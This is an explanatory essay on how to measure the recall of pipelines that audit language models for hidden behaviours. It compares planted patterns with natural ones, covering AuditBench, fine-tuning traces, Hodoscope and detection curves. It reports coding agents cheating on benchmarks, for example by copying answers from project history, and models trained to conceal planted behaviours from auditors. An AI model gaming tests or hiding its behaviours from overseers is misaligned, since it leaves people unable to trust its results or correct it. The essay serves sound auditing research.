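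Trials of the gorilla data on language models don't show whether a hypothesis makes them worse. In *Your AI can't see gorillas*, chi-raag (2025) gave the data to ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only the open-ended instructions. Both models analysed the data and missed the gorilla. When shown the plot as an image, they noticed that the pattern looked artificial but still didn't recognise the gorilla. These models are old, and the trial had no hypothesis group for comparison.

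More direct evidence comes from *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026), a single-author preprint. Shin wrote 64 short descriptions of chest scans, each mentioning a lung nodule and an unrelated dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models reported the dangerous finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings. When asked instead for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

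The effect also varied widely between more capable models. In a smaller set of 24 descriptions, Claude Opus 4.8 reported the dangerous finding in at least 83% of cases, even when the request was restricted to the nodule. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9%, and GPT-5 never did, though only nine of GPT-5's comparisons for the ordinary nodule request were usable.

The models were able to notice the dangerous findings they omitted, since the text stated them outright and the models reported them when asked an open question. A discovery pipeline could lose patterns in the same way. If its instructions ask a reader to look for deception, the reader may notice a fondness for owls and leave it out of the report. Pope and colleagues' instruction to favour differences in content over style may have led to some stylistic habits being left out in this way.

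Shin also tested a remedy: a second model read the same description and the first model's report, then flagged anything critical that the report had left out. GPT-4o mini alone had reported none of the 24 dangerous findings, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second reader, the pair reported all 24. The second reader raised three false alerts on 24 matched descriptions without a dangerous finding. This remedy would probably help less in behaviour discovery, where the outputs don't state the pattern and it is less clear which omissions matter.

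An analyst with no briefing still has expectations. In late 2025, the data-science company Posit tested models on plots of altered data, including one in which larger diamonds cost less than smaller ones. All of the models reported the usual relationship instead. Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, illustrate the problem using a similar plot, in which more powerful cars use less fuel.

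According to Posit (2026), models have since become much better at reading such plots, though they still fall short. They also miss most oddities planted in data, such as one study site's cholesterol values, which someone had filled in with estimates. Auditing agents can make a similar mistake about behaviour. For example, they mistook one model's rising enthusiasm for sycophancy, a more familiar fault.

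### Searching for something rare

Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity most thoroughly in visual search, where people look for a target among other items. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did. The effect persists even in trained radiologists and airport security officers, whose targets are very rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate of breast cancer in North American screening at three or four cases per thousand women.

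Much of the effect seems to come from a stricter cut-off, as in the suspicion-score example. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) analyse it this way in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, when targets fell from 50% of trials to 10%, people found 40% of them instead of 58%, but their false alarms also fell, from 2% to 0.4%. If suspicion scores follow bell curves, these averages imply that people were about as good at telling targets from other items (the curves were about 2.3 standard deviations apart, then 2.4) but needed more evidence before reporting one (the cut-off became about half a standard deviation stricter).

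Rare targets are even easier to miss when the searcher has only a vague description of them. *How did I miss that?* reports an experiment in which people searched for particular items and for anything in a broad category. When the category targets were the rarer kind, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the particular items. The difference disappeared only when category targets were four times as common as the particular ones. Auditors looking for "anything concerning" face the harder version of this task, because their category is broad and the targets are rare.

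It isn't clear how much of this applies to a language model. People also miss rare targets because they stop searching too soon, and in some tasks because they habitually press the "absent" button. AuditBench largely prevents early stopping, since automated messages keep the agent working until it has used its allowance. An agent that starts each audit afresh doesn't remember earlier clean models, so it would have to learn that patterns are rare from its instructions or training. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that even in people, expectations from instructions and from experience affect search differently.

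A stricter cut-off could still affect an automated analyst that is free to report nothing. AuditBench can't measure this, because all of its target models have a planted behaviour and the agent always knows that. Testers could measure it by mixing these models with clean controls, then telling some agents that half of the models have a planted behaviour and others that one in a hundred does. Any difference in recall between the two groups on the same planted models would come from the stated rarity.

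The findings about humans apply more directly to the people who read a pipeline's reports. A reviewer who has just seen fifty harmless reports may well read the next one less carefully. Adding reports on planted patterns to the queue might keep reviewers alert, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screeners detected no more targets with extra test cases inserted than when two people screened each case. A team with limited staff time may do better to add a second independent reader.

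## Do results on planted patterns carry over to patterns nobody planted?

A pipeline that reports half of the planted patterns can be expected to report half of the patterns nobody planted only if both kinds are equally easy to find. Software testers have relied on the same assumption since the 1970s, and some have checked it.

### Estimating how many faults remain

In error seeding, someone adds known faults to a program, and testers then search it for faults of any kind. Suppose the program contains 20 planted faults, and the search finds 10 of them along with 6 natural ones. If the search also catches half of the natural faults, the program had 6 / 0.5 = 12 of them, and 6 remain. More generally,

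natural faults = natural faults found / (k × recall on planted faults)

where *k* is how easy natural faults are to find relative to planted ones. The usual estimate sets *k* to 1.

| Relative ease of finding natural faults (k) | Estimated natural faults | Still in the program |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 48 | 42 |

The search results are the same in every row, so a tester can't tell from them which row is right. If natural faults are half as likely to be found as planted ones, the estimated total doubles from 12 to 24, and the estimated number still in the program triples from 6 to 18.

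Planting more faults doesn't correct for real faults being harder to find. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a course page, gives an exercise in which testers find 73 of 100 seeded faults and 219 real ones. The estimate is 219 / 0.73 = 300 real faults, with a range of about 270 to 340 given the margin of error on the 73%. Seeding thousands of faults would narrow that range. But if testers find real faults at half the rate of seeded ones, there are 600 real faults, far outside the range.

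For a language model, the natural faults found would be the reported patterns that still hold on new queries. Someone would also have to decide what counts as one pattern.

### How well the assumption held for software

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* summarises an early test of the assumption that seeded errors are, overall, about as hard to find as programmers' own. The experimenters took 17 independently written Pascal programs that did the same job and made 408 versions with one seeded error each. They measured difficulty by how long a program ran, on average, before it failed. Both kinds of error could be arbitrarily hard to find, which supports the assumption.

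Two related assumptions failed, because errors of the same type were not equally hard to find and a seeded error occasionally corrected one of the programmer's own errors. Both problems could easily arise with language models. A test on planted flattery may poorly predict how easily a pipeline would find natural flattery, and training a model to flatter could strengthen or suppress habits it already had.

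A later comparison, *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005), found that the method of planting matters a good deal. It used eight C programs. One, Space, came from the European Space Agency and had 38 real faults that had been corrected during testing and use. Experienced engineers had planted faults by hand in the other seven, trying to make the faults realistic. The researchers also created thousands of "mutants" of the eight programs with small automatic edits, such as deleting a statement or swapping one operator for another. They then ran 5,000 random sets of 100 test cases on each program.

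In the program Space, the average set of tests caught 77% of the real faults and 75% of the mutants. In the other seven programs, it caught between 90% and 99% of the mutants but only 63% to 93% of the hand-planted faults. A single test case caught a real fault in Space 14% of the time on average, and a hand-planted fault in the other programs 3.5% of the time.

The hand-planted faults were probably harder to detect because the people who planted them had discarded about 38% of their candidates as too easy to detect and only 18% as too hard. Andrews and colleagues conclude that tests on these faults underestimate how well a method detects real ones. All the real faults in their study came from one program, which was much larger than the others, so the evidence that mutants are a good substitute for real faults is weaker than you might expect from the number of test runs.

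Some researchers have tried to use machine learning to produce planted faults that look like real ones, as Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023) describe in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing*. But a planted fault that looks real may still be easier or harder to find than a real one. The same is true of a planted habit that seems plausible for a chatbot.

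### Traces that narrow training leaves behind

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that patterns planted in language models can be unrealistically easy to find, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They examined 33 fine-tuned models built from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents. Six had been trained on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or money, and another six had been trained to play a game in which they hinted at a secret word. The last had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

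The team ran 10,000 samples of random web text through each model before and after fine-tuning, and recorded the activity halfway through the network for the first five tokens of each sample. They subtracted the original model's activity from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over the samples. Fine-tuning had shifted the activity in a consistent direction, even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning.

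A technique called Patchscope translates such a shift into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". At the most revealing of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training, depending on the kind of model. The team also magnified the shift and added it to the model's activity while the model answered ordinary prompts. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model produced the phrase "a cozy cat coffee".

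An agent running on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been trained to do. A judge scored its answer from 1 to 5. A score of 2 meant the agent had got the broad idea, such as the topic of the false facts, and higher scores required specifics.

| What the agent had | Scored 2 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Traces, and five prompts to send to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Traces only | 82% | 24% |
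| Ordinary answers, and 50 prompts to send to both models | 39% | 1% |

With the traces, the agent could usually identify the subject of the training without sending the model any prompts. An agent that has them could therefore score well on planted patterns even if it were poor at investigating behaviour.

Ordinary chat training on a wide range of subjects left minimal traces or none. Training on a moderately narrow field left weaker traces than planting did, but they were still partly detectable. In another experiment, the team compared the fine-tuned models with versions from before any chat training, so the difference included both chat training and planting. The agent did about as well as before, which suggests that the narrow training left far more conspicuous traces than the much broader chat training before it.

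Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by always slightly favouring words about cake. To test this, they removed the shift by restoring the original model's activity along that direction. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training documents, as the explanation implies. Two of the three models tested also became better at predicting ordinary text, but the result for the third was unclear.

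If overfitting is the cause, mixing in unrelated text should weaken the traces. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 training documents weakened them substantially, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a score above 2. But the added text also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, most of all in a small Llama model. A tester who wants a realistic planted pattern should mix in as much unrelated text as possible without losing the pattern, and then measure the planted rate again.

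AuditBench's results are consistent with this explanation. On document-trained models with the milder concealment, tools that use internal activity raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models, where half of the initial training conversations were generic chat. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the traces may be only part of the reason.

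Traces in internal activity don't directly help a pipeline that uses only outputs. But narrow training can also make a habit appear in unrelated answers, as when the animal-welfare model's output included a question about where a restaurant got its ingredients. That would make the habit easier for any pipeline to find.

### Planting what testers can name

Researchers can plant only behaviours they can describe, and every AuditBench behaviour has a one-line description. A language model that writes hypotheses can probably name such behaviours more easily than a habit nobody has a word for.

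Some natural patterns are as easy to describe as planted ones. Jiang and colleagues, for example, found an unplanted trigger phrase in the data of Tulu-3, an open language model. But a test that uses only patterns with short descriptions can't measure how often a pipeline misses patterns that have no short description.

Tuning a tool on the test patterns can raise its results too. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their auditing tools on 12 of the 56 AuditBench models. Those 12 cover six of the 14 behaviours, and all six also appear in the main results. One of the 12 was the document-trained model with scepticism about AI regulation and milder concealment, on which the sparse autoencoder helped the agent so much. That result is still real, but it comes from a model the developers had used to improve the tool.

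Favouritism towards Anthropic researchers was not among the six behaviours used for tuning, so scaffolded user sampling's success on it is better evidence that a tool works on behaviours it wasn't tuned for. Anyone using AuditBench to compare tools could report the other eight behaviours separately. The same team planted all of the behaviours using the same training methods, so those eight are still likely to be closer to the tuning set than a natural pattern would be.

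### Why planted patterns may be harder

AuditBench models were all trained not to admit their behaviours, and the stronger kind of this training makes them harder to audit. Nobody trained ChatGPT to hide its fondness for goblins. A natural habit could be much easier to find if the model displays it openly and describes it when asked.

Sheshadri and colleagues added this training because a model that readily confesses is a poor substitute for a more capable one that might hide its faults well. The concealment probably makes the test too hard if the tester is worried about a verbal tic, but a model that deliberately hid its aims might be harder to audit than anything in the suite.

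Developers investigating a natural pattern may also have clues that an AuditBench agent lacks. Users may complain about the pattern, as they did about GPT-5.1's manner, and developers can search their own training data. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, the only team that failed was the one that couldn't search the training data.

In the software study, the people who planted the faults threw out the ones that were easy to find. Researchers testing language models have sometimes chosen easy patterns instead. For example, Pope and colleagues picked personas that show reliably in open-ended text. The choice of what to plant can therefore bias results in either direction.

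AuditBench leaves open which combination of training methods best represents the difficulty of auditing future frontier models, and recommends validating tools on models trained in many different ways. It also says that its models may be easier to audit than models whose faults emerged more diffusely, because narrow training explicitly instilled each behaviour. The main results all come from versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and starting from a different model could change which tools work best. The agent's failures don't establish that a behaviour is undetectable, because further work on the tools could help it succeed more often.

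### Testing on misbehaviour that arose by itself

Instead of planting patterns, a tester can use natural problems that are already known. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) did this with coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. The paper's tool, also called Hodoscope, compares groups of agents and points a human reviewer to actions that are unusually common in one group. It doesn't determine whether those actions are wrong.

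It first splits each agent's work into single actions, such as running a command or editing a file. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out the names of files and projects. Another model turns the summaries into points in space, so that similar actions lie close together, and a standard method flattens the result into a two-dimensional map. At each point on the map, the tool calculates

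difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

It first recommends the action with the largest difference for review. It then favours actions that have a large difference and are far from those already chosen, so that the reviewer doesn't see the same thing repeatedly.

One of the team's three test sets was Commit0, in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a software library. The team compared 15 models and noticed that MiniMax-M2.5 often looked through the project's history, where the original code was still available, and copied it. Nobody had reported this flaw before. When the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

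The second set came from ImpossibleBench, whose tasks are unsolvable, so agents can pass only by cheating. The team compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions. The third set involved one evaluation of iQuest-Coder on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. That evaluation had a known flaw that again let the agent look up answers in the project history.

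The team measured effort by how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first clear case of misbehaviour. The table gives averages over ten repetitions, each using a random half of the actions.

| Test set | Actions that were clear misbehaviour | First case with Hodoscope | Without summaries | In random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1st | 3rd | 6th |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4th | 8th | 91st |
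| iQuest on SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3rd | 31st | 29th |

The random column is close to what simple probability predicts. If a share *p* of actions is misbehaviour, the first case turns up after about 1/*p* actions on average, which is 6, 89 and 30 here. Commit0 was an easy test because more than one action in six was a clear case.

The summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where the tool without them did no better than random order. This is probably because raw actions tend to group by software project, so two agents doing the same thing in different projects end up far apart. Replacing the summarising model and the model that produces the points with weaker models from 2024 made little difference.

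These rankings apply to a reviewer who starts with the right group. A reviewer who didn't suspect MiniMax-M2.5 might have had to read the top-ranked action for each of the 15 models in Commit0 before reaching that model's. The reviewer also has to recognise misbehaviour on sight. When the team showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent using the project history to retrieve an answer, it called this "a routine investigation step", and it recognised the problem only after the team described the known exploit.

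The three sets also aren't equally natural. ImpossibleBench's designers built in a temptation to cheat but didn't plant the cheating itself. Two of Hodoscope's three developers had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they had a good idea of what they would find.

The method can miss misbehaviour in ways that these tests don't measure. It needs a comparison group, and it loses much of its advantage when every group misbehaves equally often. Misbehaviour that occurs in only one or two runs may not form a visible cluster on the map.

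### Why known problems are a biased sample

A natural problem can enter a test set only after someone has found it, and people tend to find the easy ones first. Suppose a group of models has 100 natural problems, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Earlier methods found 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, so the known problems include 40 easy ones and 5 hard ones. A new tool finds 90% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones.

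| Problems used in the test | Easy | Hard | Found by the new tool | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All natural problems | 50 | 50 | 55 | 55% |
| Known problems only | 40 | 5 | 37 | 82% |

The tool found 82% of the problems in the test, all of which were real but already known. The 38 real faults in Space are also a sample of known problems, since people had already found all of them during testing or use.

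The ImpossibleBench and SWE-bench problems in Hodoscope's test set were known beforehand, but the Commit0 problem was included because Hodoscope found it. If the tool had missed that problem, there would have been no Commit0 test, so the first-place ranking can't count towards an estimate of recall. The discovery still shows that the tool can find something nobody had noticed.

Running two tools on the same models doesn't remove the bias. A tester can treat the second tool's findings as if they were planted and measure the share that the first tool also found. Suppose there are 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones, and each tool independently finds 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each tool finds 55 problems, and about 42 or 43 of them are the same. The first tool's recall then appears to be 77% instead of 55%, because both tools mostly find the easy problems.

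Planted patterns avoid this bias, since the tester knows about the ones that every tool misses. But the tester has to decide how difficult they are, whereas known natural problems are at least realistically difficult. Because the two kinds of test have different faults, doing well on both is better evidence that a tool works than doing well on only one.

### Which comparisons hold up

Nobody seems to have measured *k* directly by running a discovery pipeline on planted and natural patterns matched for rate and subtlety. Minder and colleagues come closest, but they compare the traces left by narrow training and chat training, not a pipeline's recall on particular habits. A tester could take a natural habit that investigators have already described, plant a copy at the same rate in a model that lacks it, and see whether a pipeline finds both equally often. Known habits would still be a biased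 sample, but this would show whether planting itself makes a pattern easier to find.

Until someone does this, comparisons between tools are safer than absolute figures. Suppose tool A finds 60% of a set of planted patterns and tool B finds 40%. If both tools find natural patterns half as often, A still does better, by 30% to 20%. But the comparison can mislead if planting helps one tool more than the other. If A relies on traces of narrow training, it might find only 15% of natural patterns, and B would then be better at finding them, with 20%, despite its lower score on planted ones.

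Comparisons are therefore most reliable between tools that use the same kind of evidence, such as two pipelines that read the same outputs. When one tool reads a model's internal activity and the other only chats with the model, a tester needs results from several planting methods, including some with a lot of unrelated training data. In AuditBench, even the best tools' advantage over ordinary chat almost disappeared on the hardest group of models.

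Andrews and colleagues point out that a costly testing technique may find more of the hard planted faults without being more cost-effective on real ones. A developer deciding whether tool A is worth three times the price of tool B needs to know how many more natural patterns tool A would find, which a ranking doesn't show.

None of these tests establishes what share of a deployed model's habits an agent would miss. An agent that fails on 42% of AuditBench runs might miss more or less than 42% of the habits of a model in public use, because those habits may be easier or harder to find than planted ones. There is also no agreed way to count them.

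Some failures on planted patterns carry over. If a pipeline misses a planted habit that is frequent, obvious and not hidden, it will very probably miss equally obvious natural habits. Success on a planted habit is weaker evidence that the pipeline will find natural ones, because planting may leave a clue that natural habits lack.

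## How would one measure and report a full detection curve?

A *detection curve* plots recall against the planted rate or subtlety of a pattern. It is more useful than a single recall figure because it shows how common or conspicuous a pattern has to be before a pipeline will usually report it, although planted patterns may not perfectly represent natural ones.

Nobody seems to have published a test of a discovery pipeline that varies rate, subtlety and briefing together. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) runs part of such a test. It plants marked text in training data and reports detection rates of 33% to 78% across 15 combinations of injection rate and model size. But its detector searches for marks specified in advance.

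### One complete design

Suppose a pipeline reads 500 outputs and may report up to ten patterns. The tester picks 12 patterns of different kinds, such as praising one laptop brand, bringing up owls, or ending answers with a proverb. All 12 should be nearly absent from ordinary outputs, so that the tester can set very low rates. For each pattern, the tester prepares two sets of altered outputs, one blatant and one subtle, then mixes each set with ordinary outputs at five rates.

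| Condition | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Laptop brand, owls, proverbs and nine others | 12 |
| Planted rate | 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% | 5 |
| Strength | AUC of about 0.75 or 0.95 for outputs with the pattern | 2 |
| Briefing | No topic, the right topic, a wrong topic | 3 |
| Analyst | Two different language models, one run each | 2 |
| Runs with a planted pattern | 12 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 2 | 720 |
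| Runs on clean controls | 60 with no topic, 10 with each of the 12 topics | 180 |
| All runs | | 900 |

If an output averages 300 tokens, the tool reads 150,000 tokens per run and 135 million over the whole experiment. Testing an agent that questions its target would take 120 trained models, one for each combination of pattern, rate and strength. That is about twice as many as AuditBench has, so a tester would probably have to use fewer rates.

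Every run has the same token limit and the same number of outputs and guesses. A program assigns the conditions at random and hides them from the analysts and the judge. All analysts are told that the outputs may contain nothing unusual. A briefing such as "look at its shopping advice" doesn't reveal the condition, because it is right for the laptop pattern and wrong for the other 11. Human analysts would need a new pattern each time, since someone who has found the owl pattern once will look for it again.

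The clean controls give the chance hit rates. Suppose an analyst examines a control with the shopping briefing. The judge can compare the analyst's report with the laptop pattern to get a chance hit rate for right-topic runs, and with the other 11 patterns to get a chance hit rate for wrong-topic runs.

The design uses two analysts because results can depend heavily on which model does the auditing. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 audited the same DeepSeek model and gave very different figures for how often it complied with harmful requests. The paper suggests trying several auditor models in a pilot study.

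The tester also has to decide beforehand how to combine repeated runs. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), one auditor's recall was 50% when at least two of three samples had to report a rule violation, but would have been 88% if one sample had been enough.

### Fitting the curve

Each pattern gets only ten runs at a given strength and briefing, which is too few to draw a separate curve for it. The tester can instead assume that all the curves have the same shape and let each pattern shift its curve left or right:

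ln(recall / (1 − recall)) = level + b × log₁₀(planted rate)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the pipeline reports the pattern. The level is a separate number for each pattern, plus adjustments for strength, briefing and analyst. The steepness, *b*, is how much the log-odds rise when the rate increases tenfold. The formula uses the logarithm of the rate because going from 0.3% to 3% multiplies the number of cases by ten, as does going from 3% to 30%.

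Recall is 50% when the log-odds are zero, so log₁₀(r₅₀) = −level/b, where r₅₀ is the rate at which recall reaches 50%. Recall of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and log-odds of 2.94, so

r₉₅ = r₅₀ × 10^(2.94/b)

If *b* is 3 and a typical pattern reaches 50% recall at a rate of 2%, it reaches 95% recall at about 19%. The table compares this pattern with a harder one whose level is 1.5 lower.

| Planted rate | Recall, typical pattern | Recall, harder pattern |
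|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 8% | 2% |
| 1% | 29% | 8% |
| 3% | 63% | 27% |
| 10% | 89% | 64% |
| 30% | 97% | 88% |

The harder pattern reaches 50% recall at a rate of 6.3%. According to the formula, it would reach 95% recall at a rate of about 61%, but the tester has no data above 30% and should report this rate only as "above 30%".

The same formula can express the effect of a briefing as an equivalent change in the pattern's rate. If naming the right topic adds 1.2 to the level, r₅₀ falls from 2% to 0.8%, so naming the topic helps detection as much as making the pattern 2.5 times as common.

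A plain logistic curve runs from 0% to 100%, but real recall may do neither. Chance hits give it a floor, which the clean controls measure. It may also have a ceiling, because some failures have nothing to do with rate. The tester can allow for both:

recall = floor + (ceiling − floor) × logistic curve

If the ceiling is 90%, there is no rate at which recall reaches 95%, and the tester should say so.

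At the low end of the curve, some misses also come from sampling. If a pattern appears in 0.3% of outputs, about 22% of 500-output samples will not contain it at all. With a record of each sample, the tester can distinguish these misses from failures of analysis.

### How astronomers measured Kepler's misses

Astronomers have measured curves like this on a far larger scale. NASA's Kepler telescope recorded the brightness of about 200,000 stars over four years, and software searched the records for the regular dips caused by a planet passing in front of its star. In *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV*, Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2020) added one simulated planet to the image data for each of 146,295 stars and ran the normal software.

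The software recovered 45,281 of the signals, or 31%. This figure is a poor measure of how well the software works, because the team deliberately made many signals too weak to detect in order to map the range in which detection goes from almost never to almost always. A tester planting patterns in language models should likewise choose rates from that range. If a pipeline finds a pattern in every run at both 10% and 30%, the tester still can't tell where it starts to fail.

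Christiansen and colleagues plotted the share of signals recovered against signal strength and fitted an S-shaped curve that could level off below 100%. It levelled off at 97% for a well-behaved subset of stars and orbits, and at about 90% for stars whose own brightness varied more. The earlier *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline II* (2015) had found that the software performed below its theoretical best but better than some published estimates assumed. Guessing the curve could therefore have overstated or understated how many signals the software recovers.

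The detection curve also depends on how signal strength is defined. *The California-Kepler Survey. III. A Gap in the Radius Distribution* (2017) calculated strength differently from Christiansen's team and got a curve 15–25% lower than the team's earlier one. With language models, the curve can likewise differ depending on whether strength is defined as the share of altered outputs or the measured rate of the behaviour.

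Size alone is sometimes not enough to describe a planted effect. *LLM GerryMandering* planted effects of equal size in different directions. An older measure, with a corrected significance test, found 43% of the effects that pointed the same way as the traits' separate effects and none of those at a right angle to them. The paper's own measure found 38% of the first kind and 53% of the second. A curve averaged over the directions would have hidden the older measure's failure to find any of the second kind.

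The detection efficiency of Kepler's software also changed between versions, dropping in 9.2 and recovering in 9.3. Christiansen and colleagues therefore warn that each list of planets needs the curve for the software version that produced it. A pipeline that relies on a commercial language model may likewise need a new curve whenever the developer updates the model.

After a dip was found, people originally judged by eye whether it looked like a planet. A program called the Robovetter later replaced them. Christiansen and colleagues describe removing people from this stage as the most important step towards measuring efficiency. Software can judge thousands of simulated planets in exactly the same way as real candidates, which a team of people could hardly do.

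Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues (2017) measured both the misses and the false alarms of this stage in *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII. A Fully Automated Catalog*. For false alarms, they made clean controls by scrambling the brightness records or turning them upside down, and counted the noise that the Robovetter mistook for a planet.

| Candidates | Simulated planets the Robovetter kept | Candidates not caused by noise |
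|---|---|---|
| Orbits under 100 days | Over 85% | Over 98% |
| Faint signals, orbits of 200–500 days, roughly Sun-like stars | 76.7% | 50.5% |

A single pair of figures for the whole list would have hidden how unreliable the list was for faint planets on long orbits, where astronomers look for planets like Earth. A discovery pipeline could be similarly unreliable for rare, subtle patterns, so testers need to measure its false alarms at that end of the curve too.

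### Small tests and repeated runs

A pipeline can get a perfect score on a small test even if its true recall is well below 100%. If its true recall is *R* and the runs are independent, it finds the pattern in all *n* runs with probability *R*ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for *R* gives a one-sided 95% lower bound, the lowest recall reasonably consistent with a perfect score. For 20 successful runs out of 20, the bound is 0.05^(1/20), or about 86%. For 19 out of 20, the corresponding bound is 78%. Showing that recall is at least 95% with a perfect score takes at least 59 successes in 59 runs.

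These bounds assume independent runs, but repeated runs on one pattern tend to succeed or fail together. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each model, so one version of each of AuditBench's 14 behaviours accounts for 224 runs. If any two runs on the same behaviour have a correlation of 0.5, which is an assumed but plausible figure, the number of independent trials they are worth is

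224 / (1 + 15 × 0.5) ≈ 26

At a recall of 50%, the margin of error is then 19 points instead of 6.5. More runs on the same behaviours would barely reduce it, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 14 / 0.5 = 28 independent trials. Testing more behaviours reduces it much more.

| Patterns | Runs on each | Total runs | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16 | 224 | 26 |
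| 28 | 8 | 224 | 50 |
| 56 | 4 | 224 | 90 |
| 224 | 1 | 224 | 224 |

The 900-run design has the same problem. Its 720 runs with planted patterns involve only 12 patterns, so at the same correlation they give about as much information as 24 independent trials. The estimate of average recall for patterns in general would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A tester who mainly wants that average should plant more patterns and drop some of the other conditions.

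The design is much better at comparing conditions, because each pattern appears under all of them and its difficulty cancels out. If the correlation comes entirely from differences in difficulty, and a briefing helps every pattern equally, the margin of error on the difference between two briefings is about 6 points.

The Kepler team planted one signal in each of many stars. They also planted about 600,000 signals in each of roughly 100 stars, using a later stage of the processing that takes less computation. These deeper tests showed how much a star's own noise affected detection, which the average over many stars had hidden. Someone testing a discovery pipeline could similarly give most patterns a few runs and one or two patterns several hundred, to check whether the curve has the assumed shape.

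### Two audits that publish their own sensitivity

Two audits from 2026 provide examples of published sensitivity figures, although neither tests a discovery pipeline. Both look for *benchmark contamination*, where a model has seen test questions in training and scores higher as a result.

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) compare a model's accuracy on public questions with its accuracy on reworded versions. To measure sensitivity, they changed some real results so that the model did better on the public wording by a known amount, then counted how many of 4,000 simulated audits detected the advantage. The basic test checks only whether the advantage is distinguishable from zero. The full rule also uses private control questions to allow for the possibility that rewording made the questions harder. The table gives detection rates on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

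| Planted advantage | Basic test, 200 questions | Full rule, 200 questions and 60 controls | Full rule, 800 questions and 200 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 53% | 0% | 6% |
| 10 points | 96% | 5% | 58% |
| 15 points | 100% | 23% | 98% |
| 20 points | 100% | 58% | 100% |

The full rule produced a false claim in at most 0.4% of simulated audits with nothing planted. Opoku and Banahene applied it to five real models on two benchmarks and found no contamination in any of the ten cases. The table shows that these results rule out only very large advantages, so they don't establish that the models were clean.

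Even the table overstates what the audit can detect, because the simulation altered scores rather than models. In a separate experiment, the team trained four small models on leaked questions. Accuracy on the leaked wording rose by 25 points compared with questions that hadn't leaked, but it also rose by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen. An audit that compares the two wordings can detect only the difference of about 6 points.

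A test that plants an effect near the end of a process doesn't measure losses in earlier steps. Christiansen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by adding their simulated planets to the image data instead of the finished brightness records.

In one training experiment, the planting failed, and accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 22 points relative to the other questions. Training had appeared to go normally, and only a check the team had specified in advance caught the problem. In the experiment with four models, repeating the training with three more random seeds didn't narrow the uncertainty about how much of the gain carried over to new wordings, because every run used the same questions.

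Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, tried to predict an audit's sensitivity before running it. They took texts that a model had or hadn't seen in training and measured the gap between a detector's average scores for the two groups, divided by the spread of scores for unseen texts. If this ratio is *e* and a share α of a benchmark has leaked, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detection is roughly

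m = (2.49 / (αe))²

In one set of six tests, the ratio explained 83–98% of the variation in later detection rates. But all six failed a validity check because a program that read only the texts could tell which group they came from. The detector may therefore have been responding to the texts' content and not to the model's memory of them.

Nine later tests passed that check, but the formula for choosing the number of questions failed in all nine. The audits should have detected contamination 80% of the time, but did so between 1% and 74% of the time. Shihab and colleagues suspect that the formula's bell-curve approximation breaks down at the small samples it recommends and that their significance test was too cautious, but they didn't test these explanations separately.

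Simulating the actual test at each possible sample size worked much better than using the formula. The simulations produced a sample size in eight of the nine cases, and the detection rates at those sizes were between 78.5% and 92%. In the ninth case they produced none, whereas the formula had given 22 questions, which resulted in a detection rate of 1%.

The sample-size formulas given earlier for rates and subtlety are approximations, so a tester should simulate the whole analysis, including the judge and any correction for multiple tests, before setting a budget.

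### Reading an empty report

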